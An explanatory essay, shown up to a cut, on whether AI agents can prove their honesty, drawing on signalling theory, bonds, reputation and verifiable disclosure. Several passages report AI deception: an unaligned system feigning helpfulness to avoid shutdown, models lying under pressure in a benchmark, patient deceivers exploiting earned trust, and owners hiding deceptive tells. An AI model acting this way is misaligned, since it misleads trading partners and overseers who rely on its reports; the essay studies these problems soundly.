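# Can an honest AI agent prove its honesty to other agents?

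## Why an honest agent's word proves little by itself

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes a general instruction from a person or a firm, then plans and carries out the steps with little supervision. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes how firms in finance and health care already run agents that deal with other organisations and take irreversible actions. Each agent acts for somebody and knows things the others do not, and some agents will mislead the others when they benefit from it. How an honest agent could show its honesty is partly a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and partly one in computer security.

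Suppose a manufacturer's agent is looking for a new component supplier. A supplier's agent replies that its firm meets the specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The two firms have never dealt with each other, and the manufacturer's agent cannot check the claims because the records behind them are confidential. This example comes from the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch in November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from the UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA). Human auditors currently check such claims, but CCTI considers them too slow and too expensive for agents that negotiate in large numbers.

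### Honesty, truth and alignment

Game theorists call a private fact about a player its type. The type that matters to the manufacturer is whether the supplier's agent is honest or a deceiver. An honest agent does not try to make others believe what it takes to be false. A deceiver will mislead others when it gains by doing so, and it can copy any message an honest agent sends. It may tell the truth for years, as long as it benefits from doing so.

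An agent is honest if it says what it believes, and truthful if what it says matches the facts. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define both formally, using one probability model for the world and another for the agent's picture of the world. An agent that answers y when asked about a quantity Y is truthful if Y equals y, and honest if y is the value its own model makes most probable, given what it has observed. Suppose the supplier's emissions meter reads too low and the agent doesn't suspect a fault. If it reports the reading, it is honest but wrong. If the meter reads too high, an agent that believes the reading but invents a lower figure to deceive may happen to give the true one, but it is still dishonest.

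Tests of language models show that a more accurate model is not necessarily a more honest one. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. For each example, they asked a factual question several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believed. They also put the model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, and counted a lie when the answer under pressure contradicted the belief. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still applies. A supplier's agent that does very well on factual tests has shown only that it knows a great deal.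 The manufacturer could not simply use the same method to test the agent's honesty, because it relies on a sincere answer to the neutral question, and a deceiver in a negotiation has no reason to give one.

Alignment is different again. An agent is aligned when it has the goals its makers or users meant it to have. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares achieving this to writing a complete contract, because designers cannot spell out every case in advance and so nobody can be sure what goals the finished system has. This is mainly a problem for the agent's own makers and users. An agent perfectly aligned with a crooked supplier will lie to the manufacturer on the supplier's behalf, while an agent with goals nobody intended might never lie. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan for the programme that funds CCTI, accordingly treats alignment and coordination between agents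 as separate problems, and proposes to make progress on coordination even with agents that are "stupid" or "misaligned".

### What a message does to a belief

Let the manufacturer's agent begin with a probability of 0.6 that the supplier's agent is honest. Bayes' rule gives the probability it should hold after seeing some piece of evidence E:

P(honest | E) = 0.6 × P(E | honest) ÷ [0.6 × P(E | honest) + 0.4 × P(E | deceiver)]

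Let E be the message "I am honest". An honest agent sends it, and so does a deceiver, because the message is easy to copy. Both conditional probabilities equal 1, so the formula gives 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), and the probability that the agent is honest stays at 0.6. The result would be the same if each type sent the message only half the time, because the halves would cancel. A longer or more detailed assurance doesn't change the probability either if a deceiver can copy that too.

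Now let E be something that honest agents produce 90% of the time and deceivers 10% of the time, perhaps a certificate from a strict auditor. The formula gives 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93. The ratio of 90 to 10 multiplies the odds on honesty by nine, from 3 to 2 up to 27 to 2. A missing certificate lowers the probability to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.36), or about 0.14, even for the tenth of honest agents who cannot produce one.

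An agent's claim to be honest carries no weight by itself, because deceivers have no reason not to make it too. If only honest agents made the claim, buyers would believe it, and a deceiver would then have every reason to make it. Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for messages like this, which are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked.

An agent's actions can be just as uninformative as its word. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game in which an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned, and only the system knows which. The system decides whether to help people, and a human overseer sees what it does and decides whether to shut it down. An aligned system gains 1 point by helping and loses 1 by not helping, while an unaligned system loses 1 by helping and gains 1 by not helping. Either kind gains 10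 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the overseer shuts it down. The overseer wants to keep aligned systems running and shut down unaligned ones.

Suppose each kind of system did what it liked. The overseer would do best to shut down any system that failed to help. But an unaligned system facing that overseer scores 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses to help and −1 + 10 = 9 if it helps. So both kinds of system help, and the overseer learns nothing from their behavior and leaves them all running. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own strategy. By helping, the unaligned system loses 2 points but gains 20 from being left running. It would stop pretending only if helping lost it more points than it gained, which is the idea behind costly signals.

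### Five things an agent might prove

"I am honest" runs together several claims that call for different evidence. The supplier's agent might want to prove any of these:

1. Who it is: which firm it acts for, and whether it is the agent that the manufacturer dealt with last time. A digital signature can tie a message to whoever holds a particular secret key.
2. Which code it runs. Some computer chips can sign a statement of this, an attestation.
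3. That one statement is true, for instance that last year's emissions stayed under a limit. It needs evidence that could not exist if the statement were false.
4. What it will do, such as deliver by a certain date. A binding contract would serve, or a deposit that the supplier loses by failing.
5. What it is disposed to do when a lie would pay and nobody would notice.

Proving one fact about an agent leaves the others largely open. A signature may prove that the agent speaks for a particular firm, but the firm may be a fraud. A buyer may know exactly which model an agent runs and still be unable to predict its behavior, because, as Otsuka and colleagues stress, the same model can give different outputs on the same input. Identity itself covers several questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which links an AI system's action to some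 human who may have to answer for it, from "thick" identity, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable goals of their own. Thin identity is enough for a court that wants damages from the supplier, but predicting an agent's behavior from its past requires thick identity. Hu and Rong, cited in *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), list six bases for trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. So far, the supplier's agent has offered only a claim.

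The widest gap on the list is between its last two items, honest conduct and an honest disposition. Honest conduct means telling the truth in a particular dealing, for whatever reason. An honest disposition is a tendency to tell the truth even when a lie would benefit the agent and go undetected. A manufacturer placing a single order needs only honest conduct, and a large enough deposit may secure that even from a deceptive agent. But if it gives an agent free access to its accounts for a year and can't check each report, it is relying on the agent's disposition.

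Good conduct is weak evidence of an agent's disposition, because a deceptive agent also behaves well whenever bad behaviour would hurt its interests. Even an agent's developers face a version of this problem. Friedl and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct, with a human engineer who marks all its training answers accurately. The agent may have learned to report what it believes about the code, or it may have learned to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies earn full marks in training and give different answers only later, on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to catch.

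From this they prove a general result about training methods that treat all agents that perform well in training as equally good. If the evaluator is perfect in training but would make mistakes in some situation outside it, such a method may produce an agent that tells the evaluator what the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest one. The theorem shows that this risk exists but doesn't estimate how often such agents arise. Methods that examine the inside of the system as well as its behaviour might still avoid the risk. But a trading partner who has watched a few deals go well has seen far less than the developer, and can rule out less.

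### Promises and the prisoner's dilemma

After the two firms talk, the supplier ships either good parts or bad ones, and the manufacturer either pays in full or withholds payment. Each chooses before it sees what the other has done. Shipping good parts or paying in full counts as cooperating, and shipping bad parts or withholding payment counts as defecting. The table lists the manufacturer's payoff first.

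| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Manufacturer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting scores 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, though both would prefer 3 points to 1. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a 4 where this table has a 5, but the reasoning is the same.

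A promise to cooperate doesn't change these payoffs, and a deceiver will promise and then cheat to get the 5. Less obviously, proof of cooperation doesn't change them either. A selfish manufacturer that is certain the supplier will ship good parts still prefers the 5 it gets by cheating to the 3 it gets by cooperating. An honest agent that proves only its own good intentions therefore makes itself easy to exploit. To be safe, it must make its cooperation depend on the other side's.

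Repeated trade can give a deceiver reason to deal fairly. Suppose the two firms trade repeatedly, and each round is worth γ times the one before, where γ is below 1. Each firm cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady cooperation earns 3 a round, which is worth 3 ÷ (1 − γ) in total. Defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, which is worth 5 + γ ÷ (1 − γ). Cooperation is worth at least as much when γ is one half or more, so a deceiver with that much patience will deal fairly for as long as the arrangement lasts.

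### Restarting, copying and editing

The threat of lost business works on people because a cheat keeps the same face and, usually, the same name and creditors. Software can shed all of these. An agent that defects, drops its identity and returns as a stranger collects 5 points a round from partners who trust newcomers. However patient it is, it will not prefer the 3 points a round it would get by cooperating, unless changing identity reduces its score by more than 2 points a round. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this choice in more detail in *Tempting the Agent*. Their agent weighs the future business its reputation will attract against the one-off gain from betraying its current clients and starting over. Newcomers attract less business in their model, so an agent that starts over loses income while it rebuilds trust, even if a new name is free.

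Copying also makes agents hard to identify. One set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can run as thousands of agents at once, and Otsuka and colleagues argue that only a tie to particular hardware could guarantee that an instance is unique. Questioning an agent doesn't help. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that two copies can hold identical memories and give the same answers about who they are, although only one of them may have the authority to continue as the original. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) concludes that nobody can hold an agent to account, or trust it with funds, without a way to tell it from a copy or an impostor.

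An owner can rewrite an agent's instructions overnight without changing its name or record, so its record from a year of fair dealing can describe a program that no longer exists. Outsiders can also alter an agent's behavior by planting instructions in text it will read. Hadfield and Koh raise the further possibility that an agent might change its own preferences in the middle of a game to gain an advantage. People change too, but rarely as fast, and others can't edit them directly.

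These same features give software some means of proof that people lack. ARIA's list includes reading another agent's code, simulating its behaviour, and making commitments that others can verify, for example by provably erasing a memory. Copying can also help deter harmful behaviour. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a regulator that wants to stop a harmful trading strategy but cannot detect it on the live exchange. The regulator runs copies of the trading agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and imposes fines in real money. As long as an agent cannot tell which exchange it is in, it may decide that the strategy is not worth the risk, whatever its disposition.

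## What signalling theory says about cost and honesty

A fine deters an agent when it exceeds the gain from misconduct. Signalling theory, which economists and biologists have developed since the 1970s, studies when such costs allow one party to believe another. In its simplest case, one party talks at no cost, and the other listens and then acts.

### What free messages can convey

Some free messages are informative, unlike a bare claim to be honest, because the speaker would lose if the listener were misled. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company that must give a new employee, Sally, one of two jobs. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and the company thinks the two are equally likely. The table lists Sally's payoff first.

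| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally and the company both do best when she has the job that suits her, so she has no reason to lie and the company can take her word. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally gets 2 from it even with low ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the company can't learn anything from her claim. The company then gives everyone the undemanding job, because that earns it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job. Sally loses most if her ability is high, because she gets 0 instead of the 2 she could have had if the company had some reason to believe her.

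Most dealings fall between these extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a number and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two prefer somewhat different actions. They showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible numbers into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true number. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and corrected them, so the theorem still holds.

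Dean's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2017) solve a case that adapts easily to the two firms. The quality of a batch of parts is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The manufacturer wants to pay a price equal to the quality, and the supplier wants a price higher by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual price and the one it wants. If b = 0.1, an exact report can't work, because if the manufacturer believed it, the supplier would add 0.1. If the manufacturer subtracted 0.1 to allow for this, the supplier would add 0.2.

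A vaguer language does work. Suppose the supplier's agent says "ordinary" when quality is below 0.3 and "good" when it is above. The manufacturer pays the average quality for each word, 0.15 or 0.65. A supplier whose parts have quality 0.2 would like a price of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so its agent truthfully says "ordinary". The agent can't exaggerate slightly, because the only other word would raise the price too far. At exactly 0.3 the supplier wants 0.4 and is indifferent between the two words. With this language the manufacturer's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.031.

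The number of distinct messages possible in equilibrium depends on b. For p messages, b must be below 1 ÷ [2p(p − 1)], which gives 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three and 1/24 for four. Once b reaches 1/4, the manufacturer learns nothing from talk. Crawford and Sobel also showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if asked before the sender learns the number.

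Even a deceiver can therefore be believed on matters where it gains nothing from a misunderstanding, such as the format of an invoice or the address of a warehouse. Dean gives an example with many parties, in which each of several villagers decides whether to join a hunt that succeeds only if all of them go. Success is worth 1 to each, and each has a private cost of going that lies between 0 and slightly more than 1. Without talk, nobody hunts. If they first call out "yes" or "no", those with costs up to 1 can truthfully say "yes", and everyone goes if all the answers are "yes". This works because a villager whose cost is above 1 gains nothing from a false "yes", whereas talk fails in the prisoner's dilemma because a cheat gains from a false promise.

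Talk can also fail without good reason, because every game of this kind has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender may as well send noise. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd between people who share a language. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. People also seem to lie less and doubt each other less than game theory suggests.

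Language models, too, respond to messages that change no payoff. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play ten rounds of four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models were versions of Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 to 9 billion weights. When each agent could send one non-binding sentence before each round, the rate at which agents changed their action from one round to the next fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Agents also cooperated more and earned more. Part of the drop came from Qwen, which without messages changed its action every round in 91.5% of its runs. These models are also much older and weaker than the ones firms now use. Still, an agent that settles into cooperation after a friendly sentence is easy for a deceiver to exploit.

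Unlike the speakers in these models, an honest agent avoids lying even when a lie would benefit it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this reluctance as a cost that the speaker bears for each lie, which turns free talk into a costly signal. But a listener can rely on that cost only if it knows that the speaker bears it, and the manufacturer is still trying to find out whether the agent does.

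### Spence's job market

Spence (1973) asked in *Job Market Signaling* what employers can learn from applicants who have little incentive to describe themselves truthfully. In his example, Group I workers produce output worth 1 and Group II workers produce output worth 2, but an employer can't tell them apart before hiring. Education doesn't affect their output, but y units of it cost a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of education and 1 to everyone else.

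| | Pay with no education | Pay minus cost with 1.2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 |
| Group II | 1 | 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 |

Group I doesn't attend school and Group II does, so the employer's beliefs are correct. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium because the two types send different signals. Any threshold between 1 and 2 would separate the groups. Group I would also attend if the threshold were below 1, and neither group would attend if it were above 2.

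A signal can sort people correctly and still leave all of them worse off. If Group I makes up 30% of the workers and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.7. With signalling, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 1.4 after costs. A market can get stuck with such a signal because anyone who stops sending it looks like a member of Group I.

The example depends on education costing Group I more. If it cost y for everybody, no one would meet a threshold of 1.2 and everyone would meet a threshold of 0.8, so the employer would learn nothing either way. Spence's general condition is that a signal's cost must be negatively correlated with the quality it is supposed to reveal. He adds that a trait may therefore be informative for one kind of job and useless for another. A weak agent may be unable to score highly on a hard test of skill, but a skilled deceiver can do so at the same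 cost as a skilled honest agent.

Burning money, or buying computation it has no use for, is not by itself evidence that an agent is honest, because doing so costs a deceiver the same and the deceiver has more to gain. Suppose a deal in which the manufacturer trusts the supplier is worth 10 to an honest supplier, and a lie would bring in 20 more. An honest supplier would spend up to 10 to win that trust, while a deceptive one would spend up to 30 and could therefore match anything the honest supplier was willing to spend.

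A useful signal must cost a deceiver more than an honest agent, for a reason connected to the deceit. Opening a firm's books to a strict auditor is a plausible example. A firm with accurate books only has to hand them over, while a fraudulent firm must first forge a consistent set.

### Peacocks, sparrows and the cost of cheating

Biologists came to the problem through the peacock's tail, which is heavy and conspicuous and seems to endanger its owner. Penn and Számadó (2019) recount the history in *The Handicap Principle*. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that peahens can trust the tail because it is a handicap, and surviving with it demonstrates a male's quality. He later extended the idea to all reliable signals in nature and argued that they have to be wasteful. Most biologists were unconvinced. In 1977 he added a different idea, that males adjust their displays to their condition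 because a display of a given size costs a weak male more than a strong one.

Alan Grafen modelled this mathematically in 1990. In his model, each male knows his own quality and chooses how much to advertise it. Females see the advertising but not the quality. Extra advertising harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. In equilibrium, better males advertise more and females judge their quality correctly. Grafen concluded that honesty requires waste and that Zahavi had been right, and the handicap principle entered the textbooks.

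Penn and Számadó think Grafen misread his own result. His equations require that an extra unit of display cost a weak male more than a strong one. Zahavi proposed this idea in 1977, and it is nearly identical to Spence's model. The equations don't require the total cost to be large, or males to display more than they need to attract a mate.

Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) proved in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* that honest signals need not be costly. Suppose an animal of quality q can send any signal s up to q at no cost, but dies if s is higher than q. Every animal then signals its true quality, and receivers can believe all the signals. The threat of death keeps the signals honest, although no animal dies or bears any other cost. They also show that a smooth cost function can replace the threat of death, provided that it rises steeply just beyond the truth.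 To find out why a signal is honest, one should therefore measure the cost a cheat would bear, which may be far higher than the cost to any honest signaller.

Honest signals can be free in other models too. According to Penn and Számadó, Magnus Enquist described one in 1985, in which weak and strong animals compete for food and may use either of two free signals. A weak animal that claims to be strong scares off other weak ones but risks a fight with a strong one, and if the fight costs enough, it will not bluff. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, found that signals can be both free and honest in the Sir Philip Sidney game, a standard model of begging between relatives, and showed that all participants do better with such signals than with costly ones. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* describes an experiment with human participants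 that tested whether costs to high-quality senders are enough to keep signals honest, or whether senders of low and high quality must face different trade-offs. The result favoured different trade-offs. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, by Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), makes a similar claim in its title.

Honest signals can still be costly, even though there is a strong case that honesty doesn't generally require waste. Lachmann and colleagues point out that begging attracts predators however hungry a chick is, so honest chicks bear the cost as well as those that exaggerate. Communication can also persist without being fully honest. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* (Kane and Zollman, 2015) reports that in computer simulations of the Sir Philip Sidney game, evolution was far more likely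 to produce partly honest signalling than handicaps.

We should expect costly signals where the signaller's and receiver's interests differ and the receiver can't verify the claim. Elsewhere, signals that take little to produce should be enough. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow, whose black throat patch advertises fighting ability and takes almost nothing to grow. Other sparrows can check the claim by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight, and they attack a bird whose patch is too large. A peahen can't check a male's genes until her chicks grow up, when it is too late to punish him.

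An emissions figure is like the sparrow's patch if the manufacturer can inspect the meter and penalise a false report. An honest disposition is like the peacock's genes, since it shows only later, when a lie would benefit the agent and go undetected. But the supplier's agent has no known equivalent of the peacock's tail, since nobody has found a display that an honest program can produce more easily than a dishonest one.

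Another advantage of penalties imposed by the receiver is that a cheat can't lower them the way it can lower production costs. Signallers keep finding easier ways to produce a signal, which can eventually make it worthless. With software this may happen quickly, because any proof that consists of spending computer time gets cheaper with each new chip. But receivers base penalties on what they believe the signaller did, and they may be mistaken. Lachmann and colleagues note that if sparrows often misread each other's patches, there will be costly fights even when every patch is honest.

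### A worked example: posting a bond

Two firms can create a penalty for lying by having the supplier post a bond, a sum that it forfeits if a referee decides it lied. Let V = 10 be the value to the supplier of a dealing in which the manufacturer trusts it, and G = 20 the extra gain from a lie. The referee catches a lie with probability d = 0.5, and wrongly punishes an honest supplier with probability f = 0.02. Without a bond there is no trust, and the supplier gets 0. With a bond of B = 50, the expected results are:

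| Supplier's conduct | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Posts the bond and tells the truth | 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 9 |
| Posts the bond and lies | 10 + 20 − 0.5 × 50 = 5 |

Telling the truth pays better than lying when V − fB is greater than V + G − dB, which means that B must exceed G ÷ (d − f), here 20 ÷ 0.48 or about 42. An honest supplier will post the bond as long as V − fB is above 0, which means that B must be below V ÷ f, here 500. Any bond between 42 and 500 meets both conditions. A bond of 50 deters lying, yet an honest supplier expects to lose only 1, and would lose nothing with a perfect referee. This is the result of Lachmann and colleagues applied to commerce.

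If the referee catches only one lie in twenty (d = 0.05), the bond must exceed 20 ÷ 0.03, or about 667, to deter lying. But an honest supplier won't post more than 500, because at 667 it would expect to lose about 13 through false verdicts in order to earn 10, so no bond works. Both conditions can hold only if d is greater than f × (1 + G/V). With these numbers, the referee must be more than three times as likely to punish a liar as to punish an honest supplier. It can achieve this by catching more lies or by punishing fewer honest suppliers. If f fell to 0.01, any bond between 500 and 1,000 would work, even with d at 0.05.

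The more the supplier could gain by lying, the larger the bond has to be. A bond of 50 deters a lie worth up to 24, but the manufacturer has to guess what a lie is worth to the supplier because it can't see the supplier's affairs. The supplier must also have the money and be willing to tie it up. If the manufacturer keeps forfeited bonds, it has a motive to make false accusations, which raises f.

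Even where the bond works, it doesn't reveal what kind of agent posted it. A deceiver earns 9 by posting the bond and telling the truth, 5 by posting it and lying, and 0 by staying away. So it posts the bond and tells the truth, exactly as an honest agent does. Both types send the same signal, which game theorists call pooling. If the manufacturer began with a probability of 0.6 that the agent is honest, it should still hold 0.6 after seeing the bond, and even after a hundred honest dealings under it. The bond secures honest conduct in those dealings, but the manufacturer learns nothing about what the agent would do without it.

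The bond can exclude one kind of bad agent, the kind that lies whether or not lying is profitable, perhaps because of a fault in its training. Such an agent's expected payoff is 30 − 0.5B, which is negative when the bond is above 60, so an owner who knows about the fault has a reason to keep the agent out of the market. An agent that lies only when lying is profitable will still enter at any bond that an honest agent would accept.

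### Reputation and the patient deceiver

Future business can take the place of a bond, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Spence had left it out of his model on purpose: job applicants enter the market too seldom to build a name for truthfulness, so the cost of education has to do that work. Suppose instead that the two firms keep trading, with each dealing again worth γ times the one before, and that the manufacturer ends the relationship when it catches a lie. Leave false accusations aside for a moment. A deceiver tells the truth if

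d × γV ÷ (1 − γ) ≥ G

The left side is the chance of getting caught times the value of all later dealings. If V = 10, G = 20 and the manufacturer catches every lie, γ must be at least 2/3. If it catches half the lies, γ must be at least 0.8, and if it catches one in twenty, about 0.98.

False accusations make this harder. At f = 0.02, even a completely honest supplier lasts only fifty dealings on average before a false verdict ends the relationship. Its future trade is therefore worth at most 50 × 10 = 500, which is also the largest bond it would post. Deterrence at d = 0.05 requires a loss of 667, so the supplier is not deterred, however patient it is. A reputation is in effect a bond made up of future trade, and it fails under the same conditions.

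Unlike a bond, reputation does seem to provide growing evidence about the agent. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, examined how much that evidence is worth. In the model, one party must decide whether to trust another without knowing whether it is a friend or an enemy. Only actions can show reliability. An enemy therefore benefits from acting like a friend for a while, giving accurate and valuable information, because credibility creates better opportunities later. At some point, the enemy gains more by exploiting that credibility.

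If γ is 0.9, V is 10 and the manufacturer catches every lie, future trade is worth 0.9 × 10 ÷ 0.1 = 90. A deceiver tells the truth when a lie would bring in less than 90, and lies when it would bring in more. If a lie would bring in 20 in each of the first hundred dealings, the deceiver will tell the truth in all of them, then lie on a large order where a lie is worth 200. The manufacturer feels safe after a hundred honest dealings, but an honest agent would have produced the same record, so the probability of honesty is still 0.6. If the deceiver sees the large order coming, it will behave even better beforehand, because a lie worth 100 in the dealing just before would lose it the chance to gain 200 in the next.

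A buyer can learn something from an agent's record if deceivers sometimes give in to temptation early. Suppose a deceiver lies in any one dealing with probability 0.1, perhaps because some deceivers are less patient than others. Ten honest dealings in a row then raise the probability that the agent is honest from 0.6 to about 0.81. This evidence still applies to temptations of the size the agent has already faced, so a good record on small orders gives the buyer little reason to expect honesty on a large one.

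Buyers can respond by keeping each order small enough that no single lie is worth the loss of future trade. This works only if they find lies quickly. If four dealings pass before any lie is discovered, a deceiver can lie in all four and gain about 69 at today's value, while the trade it forfeits from the fifth onwards is worth about 66. Small orders also fail to deter lying in a dealing that both sides know to be the last, because the deceiver has no future trade to lose. Researchers have seen language models that play sellers in simulated markets cheat in that last dealing.

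### Frank's argument about visible dispositions

When the manufacturer rarely catches lies, bonds and reputation both fail, and trade worth 10 per deal to the supplier doesn't happen. It would happen if the manufacturer could see that the supplier's agent was honest by disposition. The economist Robert Frank built a theory of human emotion on this idea in a 1987 article and the book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). People who would feel too guilty to cheat lose some chances to profit, but they gain more than they lose if others can recognise the trait and seek them out as partners. For this to work, the trait must show in ways that are hard to control, such as a blush or a strained voice. The signs needn't be perfectly reliable, because honest people can survive alongside mimics as long as observers do better than chance at telling them apart.

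The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above can illustrate why. Suppose a fraction h of the population cooperates by disposition and the rest defect. A cooperator can give up 0.5 of its payoff to study potential partners closely enough to find another cooperator, which leaves it with 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If it doesn't study them, it earns 3h on average. When h is below 5/6, cooperators do better by studying partners. Defectors are then left to deal with one another and earn 1 each, so the cooperators' share grows. When h is above 5/6, cooperators stop checking, defectors exploit them, and their share shrinks. The population therefore settles near five cooperators for every defector, and neither type dies out.

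All of this depends on a sign that the defectors can't fake. Spence used "signal" for an observable trait that a person can alter, and "index" for one that a person can't, such as age. Frank's blush is close to an index. A toad's croak is a clearer example, which Penn and Számadó cite as a call that reveals body size because of the animal's anatomy.

No such anatomy constrains the text an AI agent sends. The agent, or the owner who trained it, chooses every word, so the text is entirely what Spence calls a signal, something the sender can alter. Choosing different words adds no cost, whether the agent is honest or dishonest. If even close study can't tell cooperators from defectors, cooperators meet partners at random and earn an average of 3h, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. Defectors earn 5h + (1 − h), which is always more. The honest disposition then disappears from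 the population unless someone keeps supplying it for other reasons.

Slips by present-day models could serve the purpose of a blush for a time, but an agent's owner can hide them or train them away. A deceptive agent may contradict itself under long questioning, or take longer to answer when it has to invent something. The owner can add a delay to every answer, filter the text before it goes out, and rehearse the agent against the buyers' own test as many times as it likes before any buyer meets the agent. Once one program has learned to pass, every copy of it passes, whereas a human impostor needs years to learn to control one face and can't copy the skill to anyone else. Frank's argument needs signs that remain hard to fake as mimics improve, and there is little reason to expect that of anything in an agent's messages.

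Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, argues that hard-to-fake signals are favoured when signallers and receivers have conflicting interests as broad classes but particular signallers and receivers have common ones. Suppliers as a class would like buyers to be credulous, but an honest supplier and its buyer both gain if the buyer can recognise honesty.

An agent's closest equivalent to a body is its program and the program's internal activity as it runs. In Qwen and Falcon, Lorè and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from messages that put the agent's own interests first. When they removed the pattern during the prisoner's dilemma, the agents changed their actions more often, so it had some influence on how they played. But the pattern does not establish that an agent is honest, and the experimenters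 could look for it only because they had the models' weights. A trading partner usually sees only messages. If the owner offers to show the agent's internal activity, the partner needs some assurance that the activity comes from the agent it is dealing with. The owner might also have trained the agent to display a reassuring pattern. Penn and Számadó recommend that biologists call a trait only a "putative" index until someone has demonstrated the constraint that prevents faking, and nobody has yet demonstrated one for honesty in a language model.

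## What theory says about claims that can be checked

Nobody can yet tell from an agent's messages whether it is honest, but many of its statements are about things that leave evidence, such as a meter reading or a bank balance. A verifiable claim comes with evidence that could not exist if the claim were false. When an agent can make verifiable claims, a listener can also learn from the ones it leaves out.

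### Why silence is bad news

Suppose a batch of parts is worth 2, 6 or 10 to the manufacturer, with equal probability. Only the supplier's agent knows which. It can prove the value at no cost with an unforgeable test certificate, or say nothing. The manufacturer pays what it expects the batch to be worth.

1. If every supplier kept silent, the manufacturer would pay the average, 6. A supplier with a batch worth 10 does better by showing its certificate.
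2. The silent suppliers then have batches worth 2 or 6, so the manufacturer pays them 4. A supplier with a batch worth 6 now does better by showing its certificate too.
3. Only the batches worth 2 remain, and the manufacturer pays 2 for them. Their suppliers get the same price whether they show a certificate or not.

Economists call this unravelling. Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981, and *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) restates the argument for a continuous range of qualities. Unravelling works whether or not the supplier's agent is honest. A deceiver proves its parts are good when they are and keeps quiet when they are bad, and the manufacturer pays the right price either way.

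A supplier gains little from a claim that is true but vague. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, define a verifiable message as one that contains the truth but not necessarily the whole truth, so a supplier with a batch worth 6 could choose to prove only that it is worth "at least 2". A sceptical manufacturer will pay only 2 for that batch, because it will assume that a supplier that could prove more would have done so.

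### Where unravelling stops

Proof usually costs something. If a certificate costs 1, a supplier with a batch worth 6 keeps 5 by buying it and gets 4 by staying silent, so unravelling still happens. If the certificate costs 3, there are two equilibria. In one, the manufacturer pays 4 for a batch without a certificate, so the supplier stays silent, since buying one would leave it with only 3. In the other, the manufacturer expects every supplier with a batch worth 6 to buy a certificate, so it pays only 2 for a batch without one, and the supplier does better by buying.

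Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that this is common. Full disclosure can be an equilibrium despite the costs, but there is usually another equilibrium in which some sellers keep quiet. Their rule for choosing between equilibria picks the one in which silent sellers get the highest price, which here is 4.

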